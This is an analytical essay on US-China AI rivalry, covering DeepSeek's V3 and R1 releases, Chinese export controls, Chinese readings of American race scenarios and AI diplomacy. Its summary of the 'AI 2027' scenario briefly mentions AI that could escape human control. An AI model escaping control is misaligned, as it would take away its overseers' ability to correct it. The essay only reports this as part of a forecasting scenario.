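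Taiwan is different because an American lead in AI could help the island defend itself, convince Beijing that unification was slipping away, or raise doubts about China's nuclear deterrent during a confrontation. Christensen's and Fravel's theories would then both predict a higher risk of force. The Rising Powers Initiative warns that the pressure to escalate in a Chinese-American crisis would be greatest near the beginning, which would leave little time to find out what an AI system could really do.

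Chinese leaders would also find an AI lead harder to see than an army. In 1950 they could watch American troops approach the 38th parallel, which divided the two Koreas, and in 1969 they could count Soviet divisions. They could not watch a model improve inside an American company, so they might miss a dangerous lead or, if Whiting is right that Beijing tends to exaggerate threats, react to one that didn't exist. They would also find it hard to tell Washington where to stop, because automated research has no clear boundary like the 38th parallel.

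Even so, an open Chinese attack would probably follow explicit warnings. A scenario in which China fires missiles without earlier protests, threats or mobilisation departs from most of the record and needs a reason. Beijing's recent complaints about American AI, such as the state security minister's in September 2026, fall far short of such a series of warnings. But Washington dismissed clear warnings in 1950, so an American president might not recognise a real warning.

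Covert sabotage is different, because a warning would help the victim prepare. Whiting saw a similar problem with Taiwan, where he thought relying on missiles would give China a reason to strike suddenly. The historical studies are about armies, ships and artillery, so they can't show how often China would use hackers or insiders. The closest evidence is its preference for less provocative tools at sea. Godwin and Miller describe how Beijing had civilian ships confront foreign vessels while its navy stayed in the background. In China Focus' *Interview with James Siebens on Taiwan and China's Strategy*, Siebens says that China has increasingly used military and paramilitary forces to improve its position without going to war. This fits a quiet cyber operation much better than an air strike, although wrecking a training run would be far more serious than harassing a fishing boat.

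Decisions to use force also depend on the leader. Mao overruled worried colleagues in 1950, and a different chairman might have stayed out of Korea. Xi Jinping has never commanded troops in war. WEAI's *Thomas J. Christensen Offers New Insights Into High-Level Workings of Chinese Government* (2026) describes Christensen's recent work on Xi's continuing purges. If the purges have made senior officers afraid to disagree with him, Xi may hear fewer objections than Mao did. That could make a rash decision easier, but the purges could also leave him with fewer commanders he trusts to carry one out.

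China's nuclear forces have changed the risks too. China had no nuclear weapons in 1950 and only a small arsenal in 1969, but it now has several hundred warheads. If Fearon is right, its leaders need not fear conquest as long as its warheads can survive an attack. They also have more to lose from a fight with the United States, whose arsenal is smaller than in 1969 but could still destroy China's cities. To keep American troops away from the border, Mao accepted the risk of entering the Korean War without nuclear weapons, but we can't infer from this how much risk Xi would accept to keep an American company from training a better model.

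## The DeepSeek release as a test of Western assumptions

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company little known outside the field, published a model that roughly matched the best one OpenAI had released. The release is a better test than the history of China's wars of how well outsiders understand its AI industry. American officials, scholars and forecasters had been making claims about Chinese AI for years, so their expectations can be compared with what happened.

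### What people expected before January 2025

The usual estimate of China's lag was two or three years. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told a defence conference in December 2023 that "we're a couple years ahead of China" and that the US would not let it catch up. Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of the MAIM paper, put the US lead at two or three years in May 2024. By the end of that year he was saying that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

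The US government wanted export controls to protect its technological lead over China. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and the first broad controls on AI chips followed in October. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said Huawei's latest chip was years behind American ones, which she took as proof that the controls were working. In December 2024, shortly before leaving office, she told the *Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand" and that investment at home mattered more.

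Many experts also doubted that Chinese firms could do more than follow Western ones. In a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Helen Toner of CSET and two co-authors argued that Chinese language models were well behind, relied heavily on research published abroad, and faced both chip controls and censorship. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that, on the current course, the leading Chinese AGI laboratories would be in San Francisco and London, meaning that China would get its best ideas by stealing them.

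Western analysts paid much less attention to whether Chinese firms would give away their best models. Americans debating open models mostly argued about whether Meta's were helping China. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In mid-January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released its model, the Commerce Department proposed controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones, partly because it considered them less capable.

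Chinese evidence on several of these points was available, some of it in English. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a long interview in July 2024, which ChinaTalk translated that November. He said that the company would not switch to closed models, that its problem was access to chips, not money, and that Chinese firms had to start contributing original work.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a "mixture-of-experts" design, which saves a lot of computing by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters on each piece of text. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at unusually low precision and arranged the work so that chips spent little time waiting for data from one another. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released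 seven and six months earlier, respectively.

The report also contains the figure that later made headlines, a training cost of $5.576 million. This assumes a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek stated plainly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. It also left out the price of the hardware. At $30,000 a chip, the cluster alone would have cost over $60 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent more than $500 million on chips.

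R1, the reasoning model, followed on 20 January. It was built on V3, and the method is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers usually taught a model to reason by showing it worked solutions. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this step:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question with a checkable solution, such as a maths problem.
2. A simple program scored each answer for correctness and format.
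3. The training algorithm compared each score with the average of the group and made the better answers more likely in future.

An answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Right answers to hard questions therefore have a large effect. R1-Zero's accuracy on a demanding American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer and began to include self-checks, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained it further to fix this and called the result R1.

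In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. R1 was a little behind o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%, and far behind on a test of factual recall, with 30.1% against 47.0%. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, 130 days before R1's release. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that let anyone use and modify them. It later put the cost of training R1, on top of V3, at $294,000.

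On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) gives the loss in market value as $593 billion, the largest in American history. Yet V3's cost had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week. Investors were reacting to the attention DeepSeek was getting as much as to new facts, and many news reports wrongly reported V3's training cost as the whole cost of R1.

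### Which assumptions failed

| Assumption before 2025 | Result in January 2025 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China is two or three years behind | Failed | R1 came about four months after the preview of o1 |
| Chinese firms can only follow | Partly failed | DeepSeek's methods were new, but OpenAI had shown what to aim for |
| The 2022 chip controls will keep strong models out of China's reach | Failed | The H800 complied with them and was good enough |
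| The tighter controls of October 2023 will preserve the lead | Untested | DeepSeek could have bought its H800s before then |
| The best open models will stay about a year behind | Failed | R1 was open and close to o1 |
| Frontier AI needs vast computing power | Survived | The famous cost covered one training run |

R1 matched the best model the public could use, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger one, o3, in December 2024. A Chinese lag of perhaps six months still fits the evidence much better than one of two or three years.

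The second result is disputed. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later replied that V3's training data included web pages containing such outputs, but that it had not added them on purpose. Even if DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, that would not explain its more efficient design, or R1-Zero's training without worked solutions. American researchers quickly began using both the design and the training method.

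Most of the failed assumptions were not projection. The estimate that Chinese models were two or three years behind came from testing them, and in early 2023 it was probably about right. People kept repeating it after the models had improved. The exception was the expectation that a company with a model this good would keep it secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all done this, so secrecy looked like the natural choice. But Liang had already explained why his company would work openly. He believed that secrecy gave only a brief advantage and that open work attracted talent.

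### The case that little was refuted

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this case two days after the crash. He wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was an expected point on that curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained nine to 12 months before V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million and the gap was ten months, an equally good model would cost about $9.5 million on that trend. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is lower, but not dramatically so, especially as Amodei considered V3 weaker in some important respects.

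His argument about chips was similar. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls. Nvidia then designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, mainly by slowing the connections between chips, and sold it legally in China until Washington banned it in October 2023. An export ban can't remove chips already in a data centre, so R1 showed a gap in the first rules but didn't show whether the later ones would work.

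Amodei competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls, so he had reason to play down the news. But the arithmetic is sound, and Liang himself complained about the shortage of chips. Later events partly support Amodei. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai a year later that Huawei's chips were still about two generations behind, and that engineers were losing time adapting models to them. Graylin concluded that the controls do hinder Chinese firms at the frontier, but that the firms have learned to work around them, so tightening them further would achieve less.

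The trend explains why somebody could train such a model for $6 million at the end of 2024, but not why American experts were surprised that a Chinese company did it first. Amodei acknowledged that it was new for a Chinese company to be first.

Commentators soon called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Recorded Future compared it instead to the "missile gap", when poor information led Americans to greatly overestimate the number of Soviet missiles. Similarly, people who had underestimated Chinese laboratories could now overestimate them, or treat their success as proof that Beijing was racing. Recorded Future's own summary says that both China and the United States "almost certainly" see leadership in the race to AGI as critical to their national security. R1 was evidence of what one Chinese company could do, but by itself it didn't show what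 the Politburo wanted.

### The state arrived after the success

High-Flyer, Liang's quantitative trading fund, paid for DeepSeek's early work. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with no known state investment, and regulators were cracking down on quantitative funds while he built it. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, he attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people for comments on the government's annual work report. So officials had noticed DeepSeek before the market crash, but after V3 had made the company well known. Four weeks after R1's release, Liang joined the country's leading entrepreneurs at a meeting with Xi Jinping, and local governments were hurrying to install DeepSeek's models.

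As far as anyone has shown, the Chinese state had neither chosen nor funded DeepSeek when it released the most important Chinese model up to then. This counts against scenarios in which Beijing picks one company, gives it the country's chips and directs it towards AGI. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Even if that is true, it is not evidence that the state planned DeepSeek's research.

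The government has since become much more involved. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that agencies had begun requiring strategically important staff at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to get approval before travelling abroad. In October, DeepSeek's funding round of nearly $16 billion brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

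Liang still seems to have kept control. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported in June that Liang was leading a funding round himself and had repeatedly told investors that AGI was still his aim. But Graylin reported that DeepSeek had no conventional business model and that its valuation relied on its fame as a national champion and on expected state support. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse a request from Beijing.

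So far, officials have mostly tried to stop people, technology and ownership from leaving the country. None of the reported measures sets a deadline for AGI or directs DeepSeek's research. A scenario writer could still use this record to support a centralised Chinese project, but it would be more plausible for Beijing to take over a laboratory after a breakthrough than to have organised the breakthrough.

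### From free downloads to export rules

R1 encouraged other Chinese companies to release strong open models, and by 2026 many developers abroad were using them as a cheaper alternative to American ones. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they released open models mainly for commercial reasons. Few Chinese customers pay for text models, so growth comes increasingly from abroad. DeepSeek planned to keep publishing its weights, while Alibaba had closed some of its models, which the leaders described as a business decision.

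At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI (Quartz, 2026), but his officials were already discussing limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The meetings covered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, and treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Two of the report's sources said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China.

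The ministries of commerce and of science published their draft on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine management. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises an explanation from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster:

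- companies could not export models trained on China's "core data"
- models trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size
- large models would be covered if they took more than 10^26 operations to train, had over 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable
- foreigners could still use any model through a website, an app or a programming interface

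The rules would therefore affect the transfer of a model to servers abroad but not online services, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. The same account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could release models openly and license them overseas. Its Chinese text, carried by 界面新闻's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), described the core of the list as 划定边界 (huading bianjie), drawing boundaries, and not simply restricting exports. Z.ai, which had attended the summer's meetings, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

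The October draft fits Graylin's suggestion in July that the planned restriction might be narrower than it sounded. But approval for two companies in the first week doesn't show how officials would treat a model with dangerous cyber abilities. The draft would also ban exports of AI for writing malicious code and restrict exports of AI for finding vulnerabilities.

An analyst who assumed that Beijing would reason like Washington would have predicted this case well. In June 2026 the US government had briefly barred all foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing had watched Washington control access to dangerous tools and wanted "a similar function". The threshold of 10^26 operations is also the one the Commerce Department used for closed models in January 2025, in a rule that the Trump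 administration later withdrew.

R1 would have been well below the draft's size limits. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3, R1's base model. That is a thirtieth of the threshold, and R1's extra training added little to it. R1 would probably have needed permission anyway, because it was one of the ten most capable models in January 2025.

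## How Chinese analysts read the American race story

The computing threshold in China's draft export rules suggests that someone in Beijing was following American policy closely. Chinese scholars, journalists and internet users also read what Americans write about China and AI. Their reactions are relevant to the objection that scenarios depicting a Chinese race for AGI could help start one.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

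The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* in November 2024 with the approval of all 12 members. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commissioners wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives a project priority for supplies. They defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which many writers would call superintelligence.

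The comparison with the Manhattan Project goes back to at least 2017. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. By April 2025 a commenter on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, was writing about an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" in the circles around OpenAI.

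The Chinese reception of "AI 2027" is the easiest to trace, but two later American texts also drew Chinese replies. Hu Xijin, the former *Global Times* editor, answered the CNAS passages on bombing data centres, and several scholars wrote about the executive order of 29 September 2026 that renamed AI "Super Intelligence".

### Beijing in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. They admit that much of it is guesswork. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent, and China's part in the story runs as follows:

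- **Mid-2026.** China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is six months behind. The general secretary prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies, but Party hawks persuade him to commit to AI. He begins to nationalise research and sends over 80% of new chips to a secure zone beside a nuclear power plant. Other officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan.
- **February 2027.** Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. Washington retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because the zone is cut off from outside networks.
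- **August 2027.** Doves suggest another theft, while hawks want action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. China also seeks an arms control treaty and gets nowhere. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres.
- **November 2027.** In one of the two endings, the general secretary offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. He fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that AI could escape control. The Americans refuse because they are winning.

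By August, AI is speeding up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent. The American lead therefore grows each month by as much progress as human researchers would make in 15 months without AI. This is an extreme case of the closing window that Christensen associates with Chinese uses of force, which is why the hawks are in a hurry.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give Beijing some preferences of its own. The general secretary's liking for factories fits Chinese policy, and his government mostly steals and bargains, so the United States commits the first sabotage in the story. They project American thinking onto China later, when they write that "China comes to many of the same conclusions" as the White House about the intelligence explosion and military power. Their Chinese leader adopts American priorities mainly because some hawks warned him.

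Mid-2026 has now passed, so the first part can be checked. The six-month lag was a good estimate, and the 12% figure for China's share of computing power is close to Epoch AI's figure of about 10%. Officials took more interest in AI companies that year, restricting staff travel and drafting export rules. But the companies have not merged into a national project, and Transformer found no concerted attempt by the government to centralise computing power.

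### Nine Chinese accounts of the scenario

Soon after "AI 2027" came out on 3 April 2025, a group of researchers searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs for discussion of it. They added results from an AI research tool, concentrated on 4–7 April, and analysed nine items.

| Item | Where it appeared | Treatment of China's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article by the technology outlet 新智元 | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Left out of the timeline completely |
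| Discussion with more than 36 answers | Zhihu | Debated openly |
| Video walkthrough | Bilibili | Mostly kept, without protests against the Chinese government |
| Subtitled podcast excerpt | Bilibili | Cut off before the part on racing China |
| Post by AI鱼博士 | Weibo | The race mentioned briefly |
| Long analysis by Liu Wei | Personal blog | Theft and centralisation described, with a nickname for China |
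| "A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin | Race, theft and Taiwan all included |
| Light-hearted post by Liu Pangpang | Tencent News | Rivalry left out, apart from one joke |
| Short summary | Yumiok | Left out |

Four of the nine left out almost all of the rivalry, including the only one on mainstream news sites. A reader of The Paper would have learned that AI might take over the world in 2027, but not that Beijing had any part in the story. Liu Pangpang kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and asked whether it hadn't already woken up.

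Zhihu users were the most candid. Some called the scenario "semi-science fiction" and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. One took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well. Many complained that it made China the villain, and a few responded that China should take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. The thread had about 155,000 views, far more than the other items with known view counts. The science fiction article had 24 views, and the only full translation the researchers found, credited to Google's Gemini, had 105.

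The researchers thought the cuts were probably self-censorship by writers who feared losing their accounts. The original website, which describes coups and a democratic revolution in China, stayed accessible there without special software. They suggested watching for three changes that might show Beijing had begun to treat AGI as a national security matter: consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter and more uniform control of domestic discussion, and official messages about China's AI capabilities. If such content continued to circulate, the leadership might not yet see an AGI race as a priority.

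This is an ingenious use of weak evidence, but the researchers offer a simpler explanation for the lack of blocking. Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and hardly anyone was reading about "AI 2027". A government worried about AGI might still ignore a post with 24 views. The sample is also tiny and covers only a few days. Since then, state media have begun to discuss the American race in detail, so rivalry with the United States is not a forbidden subject. Writers in 2025 may have been avoiding the passages on espionage, Taiwan and the fall of the Communist Party.

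### Slowing down and speeding up as containment

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow their progress for safety. He also urged Washington to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on distillation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry objected on 14 September, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, disagreed with Amodei, saying that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

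The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, treated the two positions as one. Its article, which the Russian outlet Sputnik republished as Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), quotes three Chinese analysts:

- Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said that officials wanted to preserve American hegemony and that companies wanted their competitors to slow down "while they keep running".
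- Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, saw talk of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.
- Zhou Mi, of a research academy specialising in trade, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

Zhou is accusing Americans of mirror-imaging. The article partly supports him, since Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both assumed that falling behind China would be dangerous. But neither Zhou nor the newspaper offers evidence that Beijing would use a lead more gently than Americans expect.

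The charge of containment has a sound basis in Amodei's case, because his letter asked for both a slowdown and measures against China. It is weaker for Altman and Elon Musk, whom the newspaper mentions only as echoing the call to slow down. The argument is also very hard to refute, because if wanting to slow down and refusing to slow down both count as evidence of containment, almost any American policy would count too. A Chinese official who accepted it would have reason to reject even a sincere American offer of mutual restraint, much as an American who believes that Beijing always races would see a Chinese offer as a trick.

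None of the three analysts is an AI specialist or a security official. The newspaper's editors chose them, and the newspaper's line was close to the government's. The article ends with Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warning that fear-mongering and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI.

### Readings of "Super Intelligence"

Comments on the renaming of AI were more varied. In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, published by the Chinese outlet 大湾区评论 in October 2026, Mei Yang took the new name as a sign that Washington was turning AI from an industry into a national strategic project. Mei knew that existing models were well short of superintelligence in the strict sense, but thought the new language was meant to stop fear of future systems from leading to controls on today's industry. American companies adopted it quickly because a technology of national importance attracts government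 support and less regulation.

Mei's main evidence was the structure of the Super Intelligence Force, which the Trump administration created on 4 October. The force was led by the director of national intelligence, reported directly to the president, and drew its members from intelligence, trade regulation and defence research. Mei thought it resembled China's leading groups, in which a senior official directs several ministries towards one task, more than the usual American division of labour between departments.

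The comparison may be apt, but it carries the same risk as when Americans imagine a Chinese Manhattan Project. Chinese leading groups work within a single ruling party. An American task force has to deal with Congress, the courts and companies that can sue the government, so someone who thinks of it as a leading group could overestimate how well Washington coordinates. Mei also thinks the new name separates today's industry from the risks of future systems, but the order told officials to use the same term for both.

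Another scholar, Jiang Yuhao, thought the new name hid the technology's weakness. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he argued that AI had done little to raise productivity outside the technology sector and could not master the unwritten knowledge that factory work requires. He also thought a few large companies were steering research towards replacing workers. He preferred China's AI+ approach, with open models that small firms could adapt. His claim that current models could handle only explicit, repetitive tasks such as editing documents was already out of date.

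Someone persuaded by Mei might want China to organise its own strategic project, while someone persuaded by Jiang Yuhao could let the Americans spend their money without trying to match them. Both wrote for the public, and there is no sign of which view, if either, was closer to the leadership's.

### First reactions to the cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. For Beijing, this was unusually close to many scenarios in which American labs privately hold a capability of obvious value to spies and Washington learns of it first.

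Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported the announcement without commentary. Its article *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026) relayed the American AI companies' assurance that there was no urgent threat to the public, and their plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

In *针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声* (2026), Hu Dingkun, a reporter for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, looked for hidden meaning in American government statements from 2 December. He noticed the plurals "companies" and "discoveries" and concluded that more than one company had found something, and that the findings went beyond a paper on quantum algorithms that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The companies' joint announcement supports his conclusions. He also quoted the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who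 advised people to assume that anything using two common encryption methods, RSA and elliptic curves, was affected. China's SM2 encryption standard uses elliptic curves, so Chinese networks could be exposed too, but neither Hu Dingkun nor Xinhua discussed what the findings meant for China's security.

Commercial media emphasized different points. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic又共同发声了，互联网即将暴露一大批风险？* (2026) began with the fall in the price of bitcoin. 智东西's *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026) pointed out that MiniMax, a Chinese company, was doing similar work. MiniMax said its latest internal model had found unknown flaws in cryptographic designs and reduced several theoretical attacks to seconds or minutes. A few days earlier, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) had reported that researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models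 with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers.

A Chinese reader could have concluded from this coverage that America had made an important discovery and that China was not far behind. That conclusion is far from the panic some scenarios predict. But two or three days of news coverage can't show how the Ministry of State Security reacted, and its officials would be very unlikely to tell a newspaper what worried them.

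### From an American text to a Chinese policy

*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026) describes how the two countries could push each other into a race that neither wants. American restrictions and faster American development lead China to seek self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it must restrict more and develop faster. Talk of a race makes this worse, because speeding up looks rational to each side if it assumes that the other will exploit any restraint. The state magazine *Beijing Review* published the essay, but Paraná is a foreign contributor. Its publication shows that the editors were happy to print the argument, but it isn't evidence of how Chinese officials think.

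For scenarios and other American texts to have this effect, each link in a chain has to hold.

| Link | Best evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese people read an American text | The Zhihu thread; replies to CNAS, Amodei and the "Super Intelligence" order | Documented for commentators and the Foreign Ministry, not for top leaders |
| Their reading changes Chinese policy | One participant's remark at a meeting in Shanghai | Conjecture |
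| Americans cite the new policy as proof of a race | Reactions to China's AI plan of 2017; Jamestown's reading of AI+ | Documented |

The remark in Shanghai concerned the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which begins by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. A text could plausibly influence policy this way, by weakening one side of a domestic argument. But the remark is one person's impression, passed on by another, and it does not identify any rule that Beijing dropped or changed.

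Washington's July plan does not seem to have prompted AI+, which the State Council issued that August and Jamestown later cited as evidence of Beijing's AGI ambitions. The Chinese government had been promoting "AI+" since early 2024, and a national plan takes more than a month to prepare. The American plan may have affected the tone or timing of AI+, but nobody has shown that it did.

The third link is the strongest, and it can operate without the other two. Soon after China released its 2017 AI plan, American defence companies and technology firms began citing it to argue for larger budgets or lighter regulation, and they did not need an American scenario to provoke Beijing first.

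### The stronger effect of controls and capabilities

Skeptics of the feedback argument reply that Beijing pays far more attention to what the United States does than to what its think tanks publish. The evidence mostly supports them. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that export controls on chipmaking equipment have clearly accelerated Chinese alternatives. He has spent decades helping American companies build technology businesses in China and wants narrower controls. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing made its companies seek approval before buying them, and remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold.

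New American models have also prompted responses. In August 2026, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported private fear in China of a closed model that the country could not access. A month later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his article warning about American models. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and wrote of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

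Chen listed six risks, and ahead of cyberattack he put threats to political, institutional and ideological security from people who use AI to spread rumours and incite confrontation. This gives some Chinese support to the guess that the Party fears AI's power to manipulate politics more than its use in weapons, though the order of the list is weak evidence of Chen's priorities.

The reply overlooks that essays can help produce the controls. According to Transformer, the American chip restrictions of October 2022 came partly from concern that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt had called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and some of the people who designed the policy came from that commission and from think tanks such as CSET. Beijing had to deal with the restrictions whether or not any Chinese official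 had read the arguments behind them.

Scenarios may therefore affect Chinese decisions mainly by changing American policy. If US officials took CNAS's advice and began working out how to stop a Chinese AGI project, and Chinese intelligence found out, Beijing would have much more reason for alarm than a think tank report gives it. It might well move its chips to protected sites, which American analysts could then cite as evidence of a secret race.

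## AI diplomacy with China from 2023 to 2026 as a test of the scenarios

Scenario writers disagree about whether Beijing would sign an AI agreement and keep it. Readers can check some of their answers, because American and Chinese officials have discussed AI several times since 2023 and have usually disclosed something about the talks afterwards.

### Four forecasts about agreements

The most pessimistic forecast is that Beijing will refuse any real limit on AI while it is behind. Kimmel, the former American diplomat, writes that China "appears to be racing for nuclear parity" instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and he expects the same with AI. Bill Drexel's CNAS report *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) also saw limited prospects for cooperation.

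Other sceptics expect Beijing to sign and then cheat. They often cite the 2015 pledge by Xi Jinping and President Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge its intent.

Beijing might also promise stronger safety measures if Washington eases its export controls on chips. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, describes this "chips for safety" deal in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* and says the idea failed in 2024 and deserved to fail again in 2026.

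The hopeful forecast is that fear of American AI will make Beijing bargain seriously. In "AI 2027", this fear leads the general secretary to offer unprecedented concessions for a pause. Kimmel mentions another scenario, Plan A, in which the United States and China declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He calls such scenarios "wide-eyed" and warns that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China.

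These forecasts concern different levels of commitment. A government may be willing to talk, endorse a statement, give up something it would otherwise do, or let a rival check that it has kept to this. A forecast that Beijing will reject inspections could still be right even if many summits go well.

### From Bletchley to Lima

In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which gave the United Nations the central role in making rules for AI and opposed technological monopolies and barriers to the supply of AI technology. Two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he stressed that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the summit that the most advanced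 models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

China did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed the next day to work with companies on testing new models. The British hosts had reserved much of that day for like-minded governments, so China did not necessarily refuse to join.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed later that month to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' accounts. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

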